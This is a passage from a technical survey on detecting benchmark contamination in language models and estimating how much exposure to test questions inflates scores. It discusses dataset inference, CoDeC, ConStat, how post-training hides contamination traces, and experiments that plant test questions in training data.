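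Such a comparison set is often impossible to find, so a later version, post-hoc dataset inference, creates one. A small model is trained on some of the suspect texts and then generates new endings for the rest. Two classifiers are trained to distinguish the real endings from the synthetic ones. One uses only the text, while the other also uses the membership scores from the model under test. If the scores significantly improve the classification, researchers conclude that the model under test was trained on the real endings. This assumes that the synthetic endings are hard to recognise from the text alone.

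### CoDeC: putting another item in front

CoDeC, by Zawalski and colleagues, uses the model itself as the comparison. It calculates the average log probability of an item alone, then again with another item from the same dataset in front of it. The contamination score is the share of items that become less probable:

*S* = items whose average log probability falls / all items.

With an unseen dataset, the extra item usually helps because it shows the model the format and style. Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, had not been trained on the maths problems in GSM8K, and it became more confident about a problem on the number of pupils in a class after reading one about ticket prices. With a dataset the model has learned well, the extra item adds little and may disrupt a memorised sequence. The same model became less confident about a physics abstract from its training data after reading another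 one.

Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and a score below 60% as no evidence. They consider scores in between ambiguous and advise comparing them with other models' scores on the same dataset. About 100 items are enough for a stable score.

In the CoDeC paper's own comparison, the method reached an AUC of 99.9%, but the datasets the models had seen in training were mostly different kinds of text from the unseen ones. For the models trained on the Pile, the seen datasets included Wikipedia, code and scientific papers, while the unseen ones included new benchmarks, news articles and product reviews. The result shows that CoDeC can recognise familiar kinds of text, which is easier than recognising a particular set of items.

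The researchers acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove exposure. When they trained a model on part of MMLU, the score also became high for MMLU questions they had left out. A model trained on RACE's training split, or on thousands of other English exams from China, could therefore produce a high score for RACE's test questions even if its training data included none of them.

### 201 correct results out of 335

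Zarzecki and colleagues tested CoDeC and both versions of dataset inference under more realistic conditions. They used 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and knew whether each model had trained on a given part of a dataset. The models were four sizes of Pythia, three of OLMo 2, seven medical models and 11 versions of PLLuM, a Polish model family. They used each method to judge whether a model had trained on a dataset's training split and whether it had trained on the held-out split.

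| Method | Correct results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 | mistakes differences between splits for exposure |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 of 47 | needs far more text than a benchmark contains |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | gives similar scores to seen and unseen splits |
| Total | 201 of 335 | |

The three methods were right in 60% of cases overall. A checker who always answered "not trained" would have been right in 66%, because the model had not trained on the split in 220 of the 335 cases. That checker would never find any contamination, however, and the 60% counts CoDeC's ambiguous scores as failures.

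Dataset inference did well when its assumption held. On four parts of the Pile, where the training and held-out texts came from the same source, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. It failed only to detect the web pages from Common Crawl, which it missed in all four Pythia models.

The method did much worse on benchmarks. It correctly flagged the training split of GSM8K, which OLMo 2 was trained on, but it also flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP, which OLMo 2 was not trained on. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the splits of these benchmarks differ in difficulty, style or construction. Across the study, the method flagged 14 of the 24 training splits that the models were not trained on and 23 of the 48 that they were. Those 14 were its only false alarms. The two groups contain different datasets, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to trust a positive result.

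Dataset inference also missed exposure to real exam questions. All seven medical models had trained on questions from MedQA-USMLE and MedMCQA, but the method missed the MedQA training questions in all seven and the MedMCQA training questions in three.

Post-hoc dataset inference found only one of the 19 training splits a model had seen. The researchers gave it 2,000 texts per dataset, about as many as a typical benchmark has, and the small model that writes the synthetic endings could not learn to write convincing ones from so few. On the Pile texts, a classifier that saw only the text could already recognise the synthetic endings with an AUC between 79% and 90%, so the membership scores added little. When the endings came from a model trained on nearly all the available text, that AUC fell to about 55%, and correct results on the Pile rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. RACE's test set has 1,407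 passages, fewer than the sets on which the method failed.

CoDeC could not distinguish splits the model had trained on from splits it had not. On the Pile, it gave both kinds scores above 80%. On GSM8K, its scores for the training split, which the models had seen, fell from 86% for the smallest OLMo 2 model to 56% and 17% for the two larger ones. For the middle-sized model, CoDeC rated this split as clean and the unseen test split as contaminated. The scores are more useful when averaged over many datasets. In those averages, text from early training ranked highest, followed by post-training data and then benchmarks used only for testing.

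Zarzecki and colleagues also applied dataset inference and CoDeC to models whose training data is not public. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that dataset inference did not flag on GSM8K's training split, and its CoDeC scores were consistently lower than those of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2. The researchers infer that Gemma 3 probably did not train on that split. The false alarms on MMLU and DROP make it harder to conclude that the other families trained on it.

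### Exams from different years or regions

Dataset inference needs a comparison set that the model has not seen but that closely resembles the suspect data, which is hard to find for school exams. RACE's passages were on public websites by 2017. Exams written after a model's training cutoff are unseen, but they may mention newer technology, follow a revised syllabus or use another question format. If the model assigns lower probabilities to these texts for such reasons, the old exams will look as if they were in the training data, whether or not they were. If the new passages are shorter and simpler, the test can instead miss real exposure.

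Exams from another region have similar problems. One exam board may prefer stories and another science news, or the pupils may be a year ahead in English. Even the way each board words its instructions affects the model's probabilities.

Older exams from the same websites would be much more similar to RACE's passages, but a crawler that copied the passages could easily have copied those exams too. The same is true of RACE's training split, and comparing it with the test split can't reveal exposure if the model saw both.

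There appears to be no published experiment on exam years or regions, but *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) shows how serious this kind of mismatch can be. The researchers trained a classifier to separate seen from unseen texts without any information from the model under test. When the two sets came from different collections, the classifier's AUC was about 95%, so the texts were easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to exposure. When the researchers split one collection at random and trained a model on one half, the classifier's AUC was between 48% and 54%.

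Before running dataset inference, a checker can test whether a classifier can tell old exams from new ones by their text alone. If it can, any difference in the model's probabilities may come from differences in the text rather than from contamination. In their strictest experiments, Shihab and colleagues required the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the classifier's AUC to be no higher than 55%.

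### The smallest exposure a test can detect

A test that finds nothing may simply have been too weak. Its power is the probability that it detects exposure that is really there. Power depends partly on how strongly exposure shifts the score, which Shihab and colleagues call the detector's efficacy:

*e* = difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items / standard deviation of the unseen items' scores.

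If a share α of a benchmark's items was in the training data, the average score shifts by α × *e* standard deviations. The average of *m* independent items also varies by chance, by about 1/√*m* standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detection with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the shift has to be 2.486 times the chance variation. The smallest detectable share is therefore

α ≈ 2.486 / (*e*√*m*).

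For RACE's 4,934 test questions and an assumed efficacy of 0.3, the smallest detectable share is 2.486 / (0.3 × 70.2), or about 12%. But questions about the same passage are not independent, because they probably entered the training data together. Counting the 1,407 passages instead gives 2.486 / (0.3 × 37.5), or about 22%. The test would probably fail to detect that a model had trained on 200 of the passages and all their questions.

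Even 22% is optimistic, because it assumes the checker knows exactly how unseen items score. In practice, the checker has to estimate this from a comparison set of *n* items, and *m* in the formula becomes 1 / (1/*m* + 1/*n*). The last column shows the effect of having only 250 new passages.

| Assumed efficacy | 4,934 questions | 1,407 passages | 1,407 passages, compared with 250 new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
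| 0.1 | 35% | 66% | not detectable |
| 0.3 | 12% | 22% | 57% |
| 1.0 | 4% | 7% | 17% |

The effect of exposure on the score matters as much as the number of exposed items, and nobody knows how large it is for RACE. Shihab and colleagues measured it for items from SQuAD, another reading test, by adding four copies of each to the further training of a model with 160 million parameters. Compared with training without these copies, exact copies shifted the score by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70 and copies with scrambled word order by 0.44. Copies of the answers alone had no measurable effect. The paraphrased set was smaller than the others, so the differences are only a rough guide. The shift might be much smaller for a large model trained on an exam page once among billions of other pages.

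To measure the efficacy for a particular model, a checker needs items that the model has seen and similar items that it hasn't. Outsiders rarely have both for a closed model. They can still calculate the smallest detectable share for several assumed values of the efficacy, as in the table, and report the range.

Shihab and colleagues warn that the formula is unreliable when *m* is small. They used it to calculate how many items a test would need for 80% power, then ran the test with that number. In the nine experiments that passed their checks, the formula gave between 14 and 72 items, and the actual power was between 1% and 74%. Where they could estimate the number needed, the formula typically gave about 60% of it. The efficacy was fairly stable between samples, so they suspect the shortfall came from the formula's approximation and the cautious significance test they used with it.

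Simulating the actual test on items of known status worked better. The simulation gave a number of items for eight of the nine experiments, with power between 79% and 92%, and correctly gave no recommendation for the ninth. RACE has many more than 72 passages, which should improve the approximation, but the percentages in the table are still only planning estimates.

A positive result also doesn't show how much of the benchmark the model has seen. The researchers derived a lower bound on the exposed share that holds for almost any score, but in their experiments it never rose above zero. Using this bound to show that at least 10% to 20% of a benchmark was exposed would take between about 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group. Exposure is also not the same as inflation, which methods such as ConStat estimate from benchmark scores.

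### What post-training does to the traces

Most people use models that have been through post-training, which changes their probabilities again. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, which makes those answers more probable, as earlier training does. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. The model never has to imitate a given text, so the benchmark's wording may leave little trace in its probabilities.

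*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), shows that reinforcement learning can also hide earlier exposure. The researchers randomly split the questions in each of six benchmarks into two similar halves. They fine-tuned a model on one half, with answers from a stronger model, and kept the other half for comparison. They applied ten detection methods to the model's own answers. A test based on average log probability had an AUC of about 75%. After brief reinforcement learning on other questions, the AUC fell to 61%, and with longer training it approached 50%. Much of the inflation in the benchmark scores remained.

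The model still remembered the questions, but reinforcement learning made it more confident in its answers to unseen ones as well, which closed the gap that the detectors rely on. Wang and colleagues trace this mainly to clipping, a standard rule that limits how much a single update can change the model. Without clipping, the AUC fell by only about two points.

They also fine-tuned finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked solutions, as the last step of training. Scores rose, but most detectors did little better than guessing, because the models had also become more confident about similar questions they had not seen. A developer who wanted to cheat would therefore not need any special technique to hide it.

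Exposure during reinforcement learning itself is even harder to detect. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that existing detectors performed close to random guessing. Their method, Self-Critique, prompts the model to solve a problem, then solve it again in a different way. It compares how uncertain the model was at each token of the two solutions. If the patterns are nearly the same, the model may be unable to depart from reasoning that was rewarded in training. The method improved the AUC by up to 30%.

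*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activity instead of its probabilities. The method removes key information from a problem and measures how much that activity changes, compared with the model's response to similar problems. On one model, it reached an AUC of 0.80 and found 46% of the problems the model had seen, with a false alarm rate of 5%. But the 30 seen problems came from the model's training set and the 30 unseen ones from a 2026 mathematics competition. As with exams from different years, the method may partly be detecting differences between the two sources rather than whether the model had seen the problems.

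Post-training can also bring back an effect that seemed to have disappeared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) added five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP, a programming benchmark, near the start of a long further training run. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After post-training on clean data, their scores differed by more than two points in nearly every case, with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The study measured scores rather than traces in the probabilities, but it shows that a clean-looking score before post-training doesn't rule out contamination.

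Some post-trained models give false alarms instead. GPT-OSS 20B had a CoDeC score above 99% on every dataset that Zawalski and colleagues tried. The model tended to end the text and start a chat or a line of reasoning, so its confidence fell even when the text placed before the item was identical to it. A high score is not evidence of exposure if the model scores high on everything, including text too new to be in its training data.

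If the developer has published a version of the model from before post-training, a checker should test both versions. The earlier version's probabilities are easier to interpret, but testing it can't detect exam questions that were used only in post-training.

### How to word a negative result

"The model has not seen RACE" is a claim that none of these tests can support. "We found no evidence of contamination" is accurate, but readers may take it to mean the same thing. A useful report says how much exposure the test could have missed. For dataset inference on RACE, it might read:

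We compared the model's probabilities for RACE's 1,407 test passages with those for 250 new exam passages and found no significant difference at the 5% level. Assuming an efficacy of 0.3, which we did not measure, the test had an 80% chance of detecting exposure only if the model had seen at least about 57% of the passages, so we cannot rule out exposure to a smaller share. We tested the final version of the model, and post-training may have weakened any traces of exposure.

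The report should also give the result of the text-only check on the old and new passages. If a classifier could tell them apart, the comparison is invalid and the test's result is inconclusive rather than negative. The report should say whether the test covered only the passages or the questions and answers too.

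## Measuring how much exposure raises scores

To correct a model's score for exposure to test questions, a checker needs to estimate how the same model would have scored without it. Evidence that the model has seen some of the questions is not enough to determine the correction. Researchers estimate the effect of exposure by comparing results on exposed and unexposed questions from the same test, by comparing results on the test with results on new questions, or by planting questions in the training data of one model and not another.

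### A formula for inflation

Let *a* be the accuracy the model would have without exposure and *f* the fraction of questions with exposure. Let *r* be the share of exposed questions that the model would otherwise miss but gets right from memory. Then

observed accuracy = *a* + *f* · *r* · (1 − *a*).

The second term is the inflation. It equals *f* × (*p* − *q*), with the gain on exposed questions written as *r*(1 − *a*).

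Suppose *f* is 0.28, about the share of MMLU's questions that Xu and colleagues found in DCLM-baseline, and *r* is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration. A model that would score 70% unaided then gains 0.28 × 0.3 × 0.30, or 2.5 points, while one that would score 95% gains 0.4 points.

A checker knows the observed score *S*, not *a*. Solving for the inflation gives

inflation = *f* · *r* · (1 − *S*) / (1 − *f* · *r*).

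For a model that scores 92.5% on MMLU, the median for recent frontier models, the inflation is 0.7 points with the same *f* and *r*. Even if the model correctly answered from memory every exposed question it would otherwise have missed (*r* = 1), the inflation would be 2.9 points. For a model that scores 70%, the inflation in that worst case would be 11.7 points. The worst case is informative only if *f* is fairly small. If 90% of the questions were exposed, the worst-case inflation for the model that scores 92.5% would be 67.5 points.

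The formula assumes that exposed and clean questions are equally hard, so that *a* is the same for both, and that memory never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The first assumption causes most of the problems in practice.

### GPT-4's exam results with and without exposed questions

If the formula's assumptions hold, accuracy on the clean questions equals *a*, and the inflation is the full score minus the clean score. In the 70% example, the model would get 79% of the exposed questions right, 70% of the clean ones and 72.5% of the whole test.

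OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared scores on several dozen exams with and without the questions that overlapped with the training text. The team removed all spaces and symbols from the questions and the training text, then took three random 50-character strings from each question. They flagged the question if any of the three occurred in the training text. They then recalculated each exam's score without the flagged questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

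| Multiple-choice exam | Questions | Flagged | Accuracy, flagged | Accuracy, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school admission test (LSAT) | 100 | 39% | 64.1% | 83.6% |
| Graduate Record Examination, quantitative | 40 | 35% | 71.4% | 88.5% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 19% | 73.0% | 75.1% |
| SAT, reading | 52 | 23% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| Advanced Placement World History | 55 | 27% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
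| Advanced Placement English Literature | 55 | 82% | 75.6% | 60.0% |

Removing the flagged questions usually changed the scores little and raised them about as often as it lowered them. OpenAI concluded that contamination did not substantially distort the results.

Most of these exams are too small to support that conclusion on their own. The 60% for English Literature comes from ten clean questions, of which GPT-4 got six right, and two more correct answers would have reversed the gap. The search also looked only for the question or its passage, not the answer. Some of the literature questions may therefore have been flagged only because their passages also appear in books or on websites.

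The medical exam is the only large one. If its flagged and clean questions were equally hard, the margin of error allows for a gain of four or five points on the flagged questions. That would raise the score on the whole exam by less than one point, because fewer than a fifth of the questions were flagged.

For MMLU, the team searched for 1,000 randomly chosen questions and flagged about 0.6% of them, a far smaller share than later searches found in other text collections. Removing so few questions could not have changed the score much, whether or not the search had missed others. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but developers still use the same kind of comparison.

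### Old exam papers and new ones

A checker can also use dates to separate exposed questions from clean ones, without searching any training text. Zhong and colleagues did this with the Gaokao questions in AGIEval. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have included the 2022 papers. They compared the 2022 questions with each subject's full set, which includes them. Taking the 2022 questions out of the full set gives a cleaner comparison:

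| Gaokao subject | GPT-4, older papers (questions) | GPT-4, 2022 papers (questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 77.8% (162) | 73.0% (37) |
| Biology | 75.0% (152) | 77.6% (58) |
| Chemistry | 55.9% (143) | 42.2% (64) |
| Physics | 39.0% (195) | 40.0% (5) |
| Maths, multiple choice | 49.7% (304) | 29.8% (47) |
| Maths, fill in the answer | 19.4% (93) | 4.0% (25) |

Zhong and colleagues describe the drop outside maths as minor. In chemistry it is nearly 14 points, though with 64 new questions that could still be chance. The 20-point drop in multiple-choice maths is harder to put down to chance. GPT-4 may have remembered older maths questions, or the 2022 exams may have been harder. Pupils' results for each year would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include them.

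*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compares models' scores on Vietnam's 2025 national exams, which had been public for over a year, with their scores on the exams released on June 19, 2026. It uses pupils' results to adjust for how much harder or easier they found the new papers. Across ten subjects, the models did not score significantly lower on the 2026 exams. The researchers rightly call this a null result and not proof that the models had never seen the 2025 papers.

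Studies that lack such a correction are harder to interpret. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent fall in scores on recent exams, which is evidence against large inflation unless the recent exams were also easier. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on competition problems from before its training cutoff. All three models tested did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the results for two other competitions were mixed or reversed. The researchers suspect differences in difficulty contributed.

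An early study of programming and maths problems has a similar weakness. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, found that the share of problems GPT models solved was related to the problems' release dates and to their popularity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They consider this strong evidence of contamination. However, popularity may partly reflect difficulty, because more people can post a solution to an easy problem.

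A model may have been trained on an exam held after its stated knowledge cutoff. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on a physics exam held in July 2025. Google released the model in February 2026 with a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Most people take a cutoff to mean the date when the bulk of the training text ends, but developers may use newer material in post-training. An exam is certain to be new to a model only if it became public after the developers had finished training.

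### Exposed questions may be easier or harder

Teachers and pupils choose which questions to copy, and may prefer short, standard ones, so exposed questions are not a random sample of a test. Li and colleagues also suspected that people post fewer answers to hard questions.

Differences in difficulty between exposed and unexposed questions can create the appearance of inflation or hide it. Suppose 28% of a test's questions are exposed and the model remembers none of them, but they happen to be easier, so it gets 80% of them right and 66% of the others. Its full score is 69.9%, which is 3.9 points above its clean score. A checker who assumes equal difficulty would mistake that gap for inflation.

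Now suppose the exposed questions are harder. Without exposure, the model would get 60% of them right and 74% of the others. With memory, it correctly answers 30% of the exposed questions it would have missed, which raises its accuracy on them to 72%. Exposure inflates the full score by 3.4 points, but that score is 73.4%, slightly below the clean score of 74%, so the checker would conclude that exposure had no effect.

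One remedy is to run the same comparison on a similar model that is unlikely to have seen the questions, as with Mistral on C-Eval, and subtract its gap from the suspect model's. Such a model may be hard to find for a popular exam.

Searches that miss exposed questions add another error. In the original example, with 70% unaided accuracy and 2.5 points of inflation, suppose the search finds only half of the exposed questions. The other half stay in the "clean" group and raise its score, so the difference between the full score and the clean score shrinks to about one point.

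### Choosing a search method by its effect on scores

*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* treats such missed questions as the main reason developers report so little inflation. The study chooses between search methods using the estimated performance gain, which is the difference between the full score and the clean score, because a good method should flag the questions on which exposure helped the model.

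The researchers compared four ways of matching questions with training text, on 13 tests and seven models. The models were four sizes of Llama 1, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three sizes of Pythia, from 1.4 to 12 billion. For each model and test, they tried every threshold for flagging a question and chose the one with the highest

*z* = estimated gain / (σ / √*N*),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on the full test and *N* is the number of clean questions. Dividing by the second term makes it harder for a threshold to win by leaving only a handful of clean questions.

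The most reliable method measured the longest run of tokens that a question shared with the training text, as a fraction of the question's length. The other methods added up all the matching pieces, even those from unrelated documents. On the ten tests where there was any gain to find, the longest-run method found a significant gain in 54 of the 70 combinations of model and test. Requiring runs longer than eight tokens, or matches that occurred more than once in the training text, missed questions on which the models did unusually well.

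The largest Llama model gained 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 on the programming test HumanEval. It gained at least 10 on MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. The Pythia models gained roughly two to eight points. On three tests, the researchers found no significant gain for any model.

These figures show that the choice of search method can make a large effect appear or disappear, but they are not reliable estimates of inflation. The researchers warn that choosing the method with the largest gain from among many may favour one that flags easy questions. For MMLU, the chosen threshold was about 0.08, so a 100-token question counts as contaminated if it shares a run of nine tokens with the training text. A run that short is often a common phrase, and questions in familiar wording may be easier even for a model that has never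 seen them.

Differences in question difficulty would also produce the pattern seen across model sizes. Larger Llama models gained more from the flagged questions on MMLU, but less on tests where the models already scored highly, such as HellaSwag. The researchers suggest that larger models make better use of exposure but have little left to gain on easy tests, which fits the factor (1 − *a*) in the formula. Difficulty would have the same effect because a weak model that mostly guesses does about equally badly on easy and hard questions, a stronger one does much better on the easy ones, and a very strong one gets nearly all of both right.

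Meta chose its thresholds for Llama 3 in a similar way, picking the one with the largest significant gain for each test. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta flagged 98% of AGIEval's questions and estimated gains of 8.5, 19.9 and 16.3 points for the three model sizes. These estimates depend on the remaining 2%, which is about 160 questions even if Meta used the whole benchmark, and questions that share so little text with the web may be unusual in other ways. Meta flagged 52% of the questions in Natural Questions, a test made from people's web searches, but found almost no gain.

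### Comparing old questions with new ones

If a model has learned a test's questions, it should do worse on new questions of the same kind. But a lower score could also mean that the new questions are harder. Suppose a model scores 85% on an old test and 78% on a new one. If other models also lose about seven points, the new test is probably just harder. If they lose only one point, the model's old score looks inflated.

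*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) turns this reasoning into a statistical test. It counts a model as contaminated if the model performs better on a test, relative to other models, than it does on a similar test. This measures score inflation rather than exposure, so it also covers inflation with other causes, such as a developer releasing whichever version of a model happened to do best on the test.

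The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a set of reference models on the old test and the new one. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models and added an imaginary one that guesses at random.
2. Fit a smooth curve *H* that predicts a model's score on the old test from its score on the new one.
3. Use the curve to predict the suspect model's score on the old test.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual score.

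The estimate is therefore

δ = *S*(old) − *H*(*S*(new)).

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the new test, so the curve predicts a score of 37% on the old one. The model actually scores 72% on the old test, so δ is 35 points. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeat the calculation many times with random samples of the reference models and the questions.

To test ConStat's estimates of how much contamination raises scores, researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama 2 Instruct 7B and Phi-2, on half of each of four tests, including MMLU and ARC's Challenge Set. The true effect was the difference between a model's accuracy on the half used for fine-tuning and its accuracy on the other half. Across 61 fine-tuned models, ConStat's estimates closely matched the true effects (*r*² = 0.94), and the method detected 98% of the contaminated models when the reference test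 consisted of new questions.

On GSM8K, the estimated effect of exposure was on average 2.28 times as large with new questions as with reworded versions of the old ones, because the models could still use much of what they had learned when only the wording changed. Comparing a model's scores on original and reworded questions can therefore miss more than half of the score inflation.

Among the 20 reference models, Dekoninck and colleagues found four cases of significant inflation with new questions:

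| Model | Test | Score | Estimated inflation | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | ARC, Challenge Set | 69.0% | 6.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 39.0% | 8.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | HellaSwag | 83.7% | 3.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Llama 2 Instruct 70B | HellaSwag | 85.6% | 3.4 points | 1.3 points |

With reworded questions, they found none. They also tested models outside the reference set and estimated inflation of about six points for Yi 34B on both ARC and HellaSwag.

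None of the reference models had a significant effect on MMLU, but their MMLU scores could still be inflated, because the method measures each model against the others. If all of them had seen MMLU's questions and benefited equally, the shared advantage would appear in the curve as a difference in difficulty. This problem is most likely with widely copied school exams.

The reference test also has to match the old one in more than subject. When the researchers compared GSM8K with MathQA, another maths test, the estimate for Phi-2 was 36.4 points. They suspect that most of this is unrelated to contamination. In their GSM8K test a model can write out its reasoning, while in MathQA it must choose an option immediately, and Phi-2's training had focused on reasoning. They also say that small differences may account for part of the drop in scores on GSM1k, which other researchers wrote to resemble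 GSM8K as closely as possible.

ConStat can't fairly test GPT-4 Turbo, because that model wrote the new questions and they may be easier for it. Mistakes in the new answer keys do less harm because they affect every model. Using ConStat on RACE would require new English exams with the same kinds of passage and question, but the new exams would not have to be exactly as hard as the old ones.

### Planting questions in the training data

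Researchers measure the effect of exposure most directly by training one model with the test questions and another without them. The second model's score shows what the first would have scored without seeing the questions. Training a large model twice is expensive, so researchers use small models or add the questions in a short extra round of training.

Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran the GPT-2 experiment that Ravaut and colleagues describe. The models had only 124 million parameters and, according to *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, the gains were modest. A model that small gets few MMLU questions right with or without exposure, so the result is weak evidence of how a capable model would use the same text.

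In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web text and varied how many copies of the MATH test set they added to it, from 0 to 3,162. The test set contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had to write out solutions, and a program checked the final answers.

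Up to ten copies had little effect on the scores. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply, and at the highest numbers of copies the models solved nearly every problem. But the largest model had learned to recite solutions and could not do the maths, since it solved no more than 0.04% of the problems when the researchers reworded them or changed the numbers, however many copies it had seen.

In nearly all the models, a single copy did raise the probability of the reference solutions above the level that the researchers estimate any amount of training on clean text would have reached. This estimate depends on extending a fitted curve far beyond the models they trained. Still, the result shows how a statistical test could detect exposure that does not raise a score.

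Multiple-choice tests may need fewer copies to raise scores, because a model has to recall only one letter per question. To solve a MATH problem from memory, a model has to reproduce a solution of tens to thousands of tokens without deviating from it. Adding randomness to the choice of tokens disrupted this. At 1,000 copies, a common setting for randomness cut the score to a fortieth of its previous level.

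Schaeffer and colleagues also trained some models for up to 16 times as long, always on new text. As the heavily contaminated models saw more of this text, they became worse at predicting the MATH solutions. Bordt and colleagues (2025) had found a similar effect on seven multiple-choice tests. Models could forget even questions repeated up to 144 times if enough new training text followed. Real models may forget less, because developers often repeat their best text.

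Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems made the test solutions more predictable to models already trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, but less predictable to those trained on more. The researchers think the second group forgot memorised solutions faster than it learned to solve problems.

### LeakScale

*LeakScale* (Singh, September 2026) used the largest models in these experiments, Mistral 7B and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Singh created 2,048 new programming tasks, each with a code and four options. A private list assigned a correct option to each code, so a model could not work out the answer. Half the tasks used SQL, a database language, and half used Python.

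For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of additional parameters, each on the correct options for a different half of the tasks. He then compared accuracy on every task between the adapter trained on its answer and the one that was not. Because both groups of answers cover the same tasks, unequal difficulty does not distort the comparison.

Each answer appeared in the training data in two formats, 32 times in each, for a total of 64 exposures. Every task in the comparison is exposed, so *f* is 1 and the formula gives *r* as the gain divided by (1 − *a*).

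| Model and task | Without exposure | With exposure | Gain | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points | 4% |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 points | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 points | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 points | 6% |

All four gains are too large to be due to chance. The models still forgot most of what they had seen, but *r* also depends on the settings. Singh ran the adapters at scales between 0.28 and 0.44, which probably weakened their effect, and allowed some randomness in the answers. He states that his results do not measure the effect of ordinary contamination from the web.

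The tasks also differ from exam questions in ways that could make *r* higher or lower. An arbitrary link between a code and an option is hard to learn because it is unrelated to anything else the model knows. The answer to an exam question usually makes sense, so a model might remember it after fewer exposures. But the models in LeakScale were guessing at every task, while a capable model mostly misses the hardest exam questions, whose answers may be harder to learn.

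Rewording the tasks barely reduced the gains, which ranged from 3.2 to 10.3 points, because Singh's reworded tasks kept the code that the model had learned to connect with the answer. On MATH, rewording removed the whole gain because Schaeffer's models had learned long sequences of words, which the rewording broke. Rewording exam questions will therefore remove more of the inflation if the model memorized the wording than if it memorized something that survives the change, such as an unusual name in the passage.

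### Why some experiments find large effects and others small ones

Part of the difference comes from how much room a model has to improve. The MATH models could solve almost none of the problems unaided, so memorization could raise their scores from near zero to near 100%. It can add far less to the score of a model that already does well.

The concentration of test questions in the training text also differs greatly. Schaeffer's largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens. One copy of the MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so the 100 copies that raised scores sharply made up about 2% of the training text. In a training run of 1.4 trillion tokens, the same share would require about 20,000 copies. This comparison is rough because the benefit of a given number of copies grew with model size in Schaeffer's experiments.

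It also matters when the model sees the questions. LeakScale added them in a final round of training, so no later training could make the model forget them. Abbas and colleagues also trained finished models on Arabic translations of MMLU. In that experiment, *r* was between 6% and 27% if all of the gain came from memory, though practice with the format may explain some of the gain. When a model sees a web page early in training, it then trains on much more text, which may make it forget the page. Even then, forgetting may be incomplete, since Kocyigit and Yildirim found that clean post-training brought back a difference in scores that had almost disappeared.

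The small effects reported for some large models are also less certain than they look. Many come from comparing flagged and clean questions, and this comparison can hide real inflation if the search misses copies or flags harder questions. Some of the large effects, including the 10-point gain for Llama 1 on MMLU, are just as doubtful because a search that flags easier questions can exaggerate inflation. Planting questions in the training data gives better evidence of cause and effect, but nobody has published the results of doing this with a frontier model.

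A checker who knows roughly how much of a test was exposed can therefore give only a range for the score inflation. Fine-tuning experiments suggest values of *r* between about 0.05 and 0.3, and exposure early in training may well have less effect. With 28% of the questions exposed, those values imply inflation of 0.4 to 2.8 points for a model that scores 70%, and 0.1 to 0.7 points for one that scores 92.5%. If the questions were repeated many times near the end of training, *r* could be close to 1, and the worst cases of 11.7 and 2.9 points would be safer to report.

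## Building and maintaining exam tests that models have not seen

Because nobody can calculate exactly how much exposure has raised a score, test builders try to prevent exposure. They can take questions from files that crawlers are less likely to read, use papers that pupils sat after the model's release, rewrite old questions, or keep the questions secret. All of these methods have drawbacks, and none keeps a test unseen permanently.

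### Questions from PDF and Word files

C-Eval favored PDF and Word documents as sources because most training text came from ordinary web pages. A crawler that saves only the text of web pages will skip a mock exam that a school has uploaded as a file. To turn the file into usable text, someone has to download it, extract the questions and typeset the formulas again. The protection fails if someone has already done this and posted the result.

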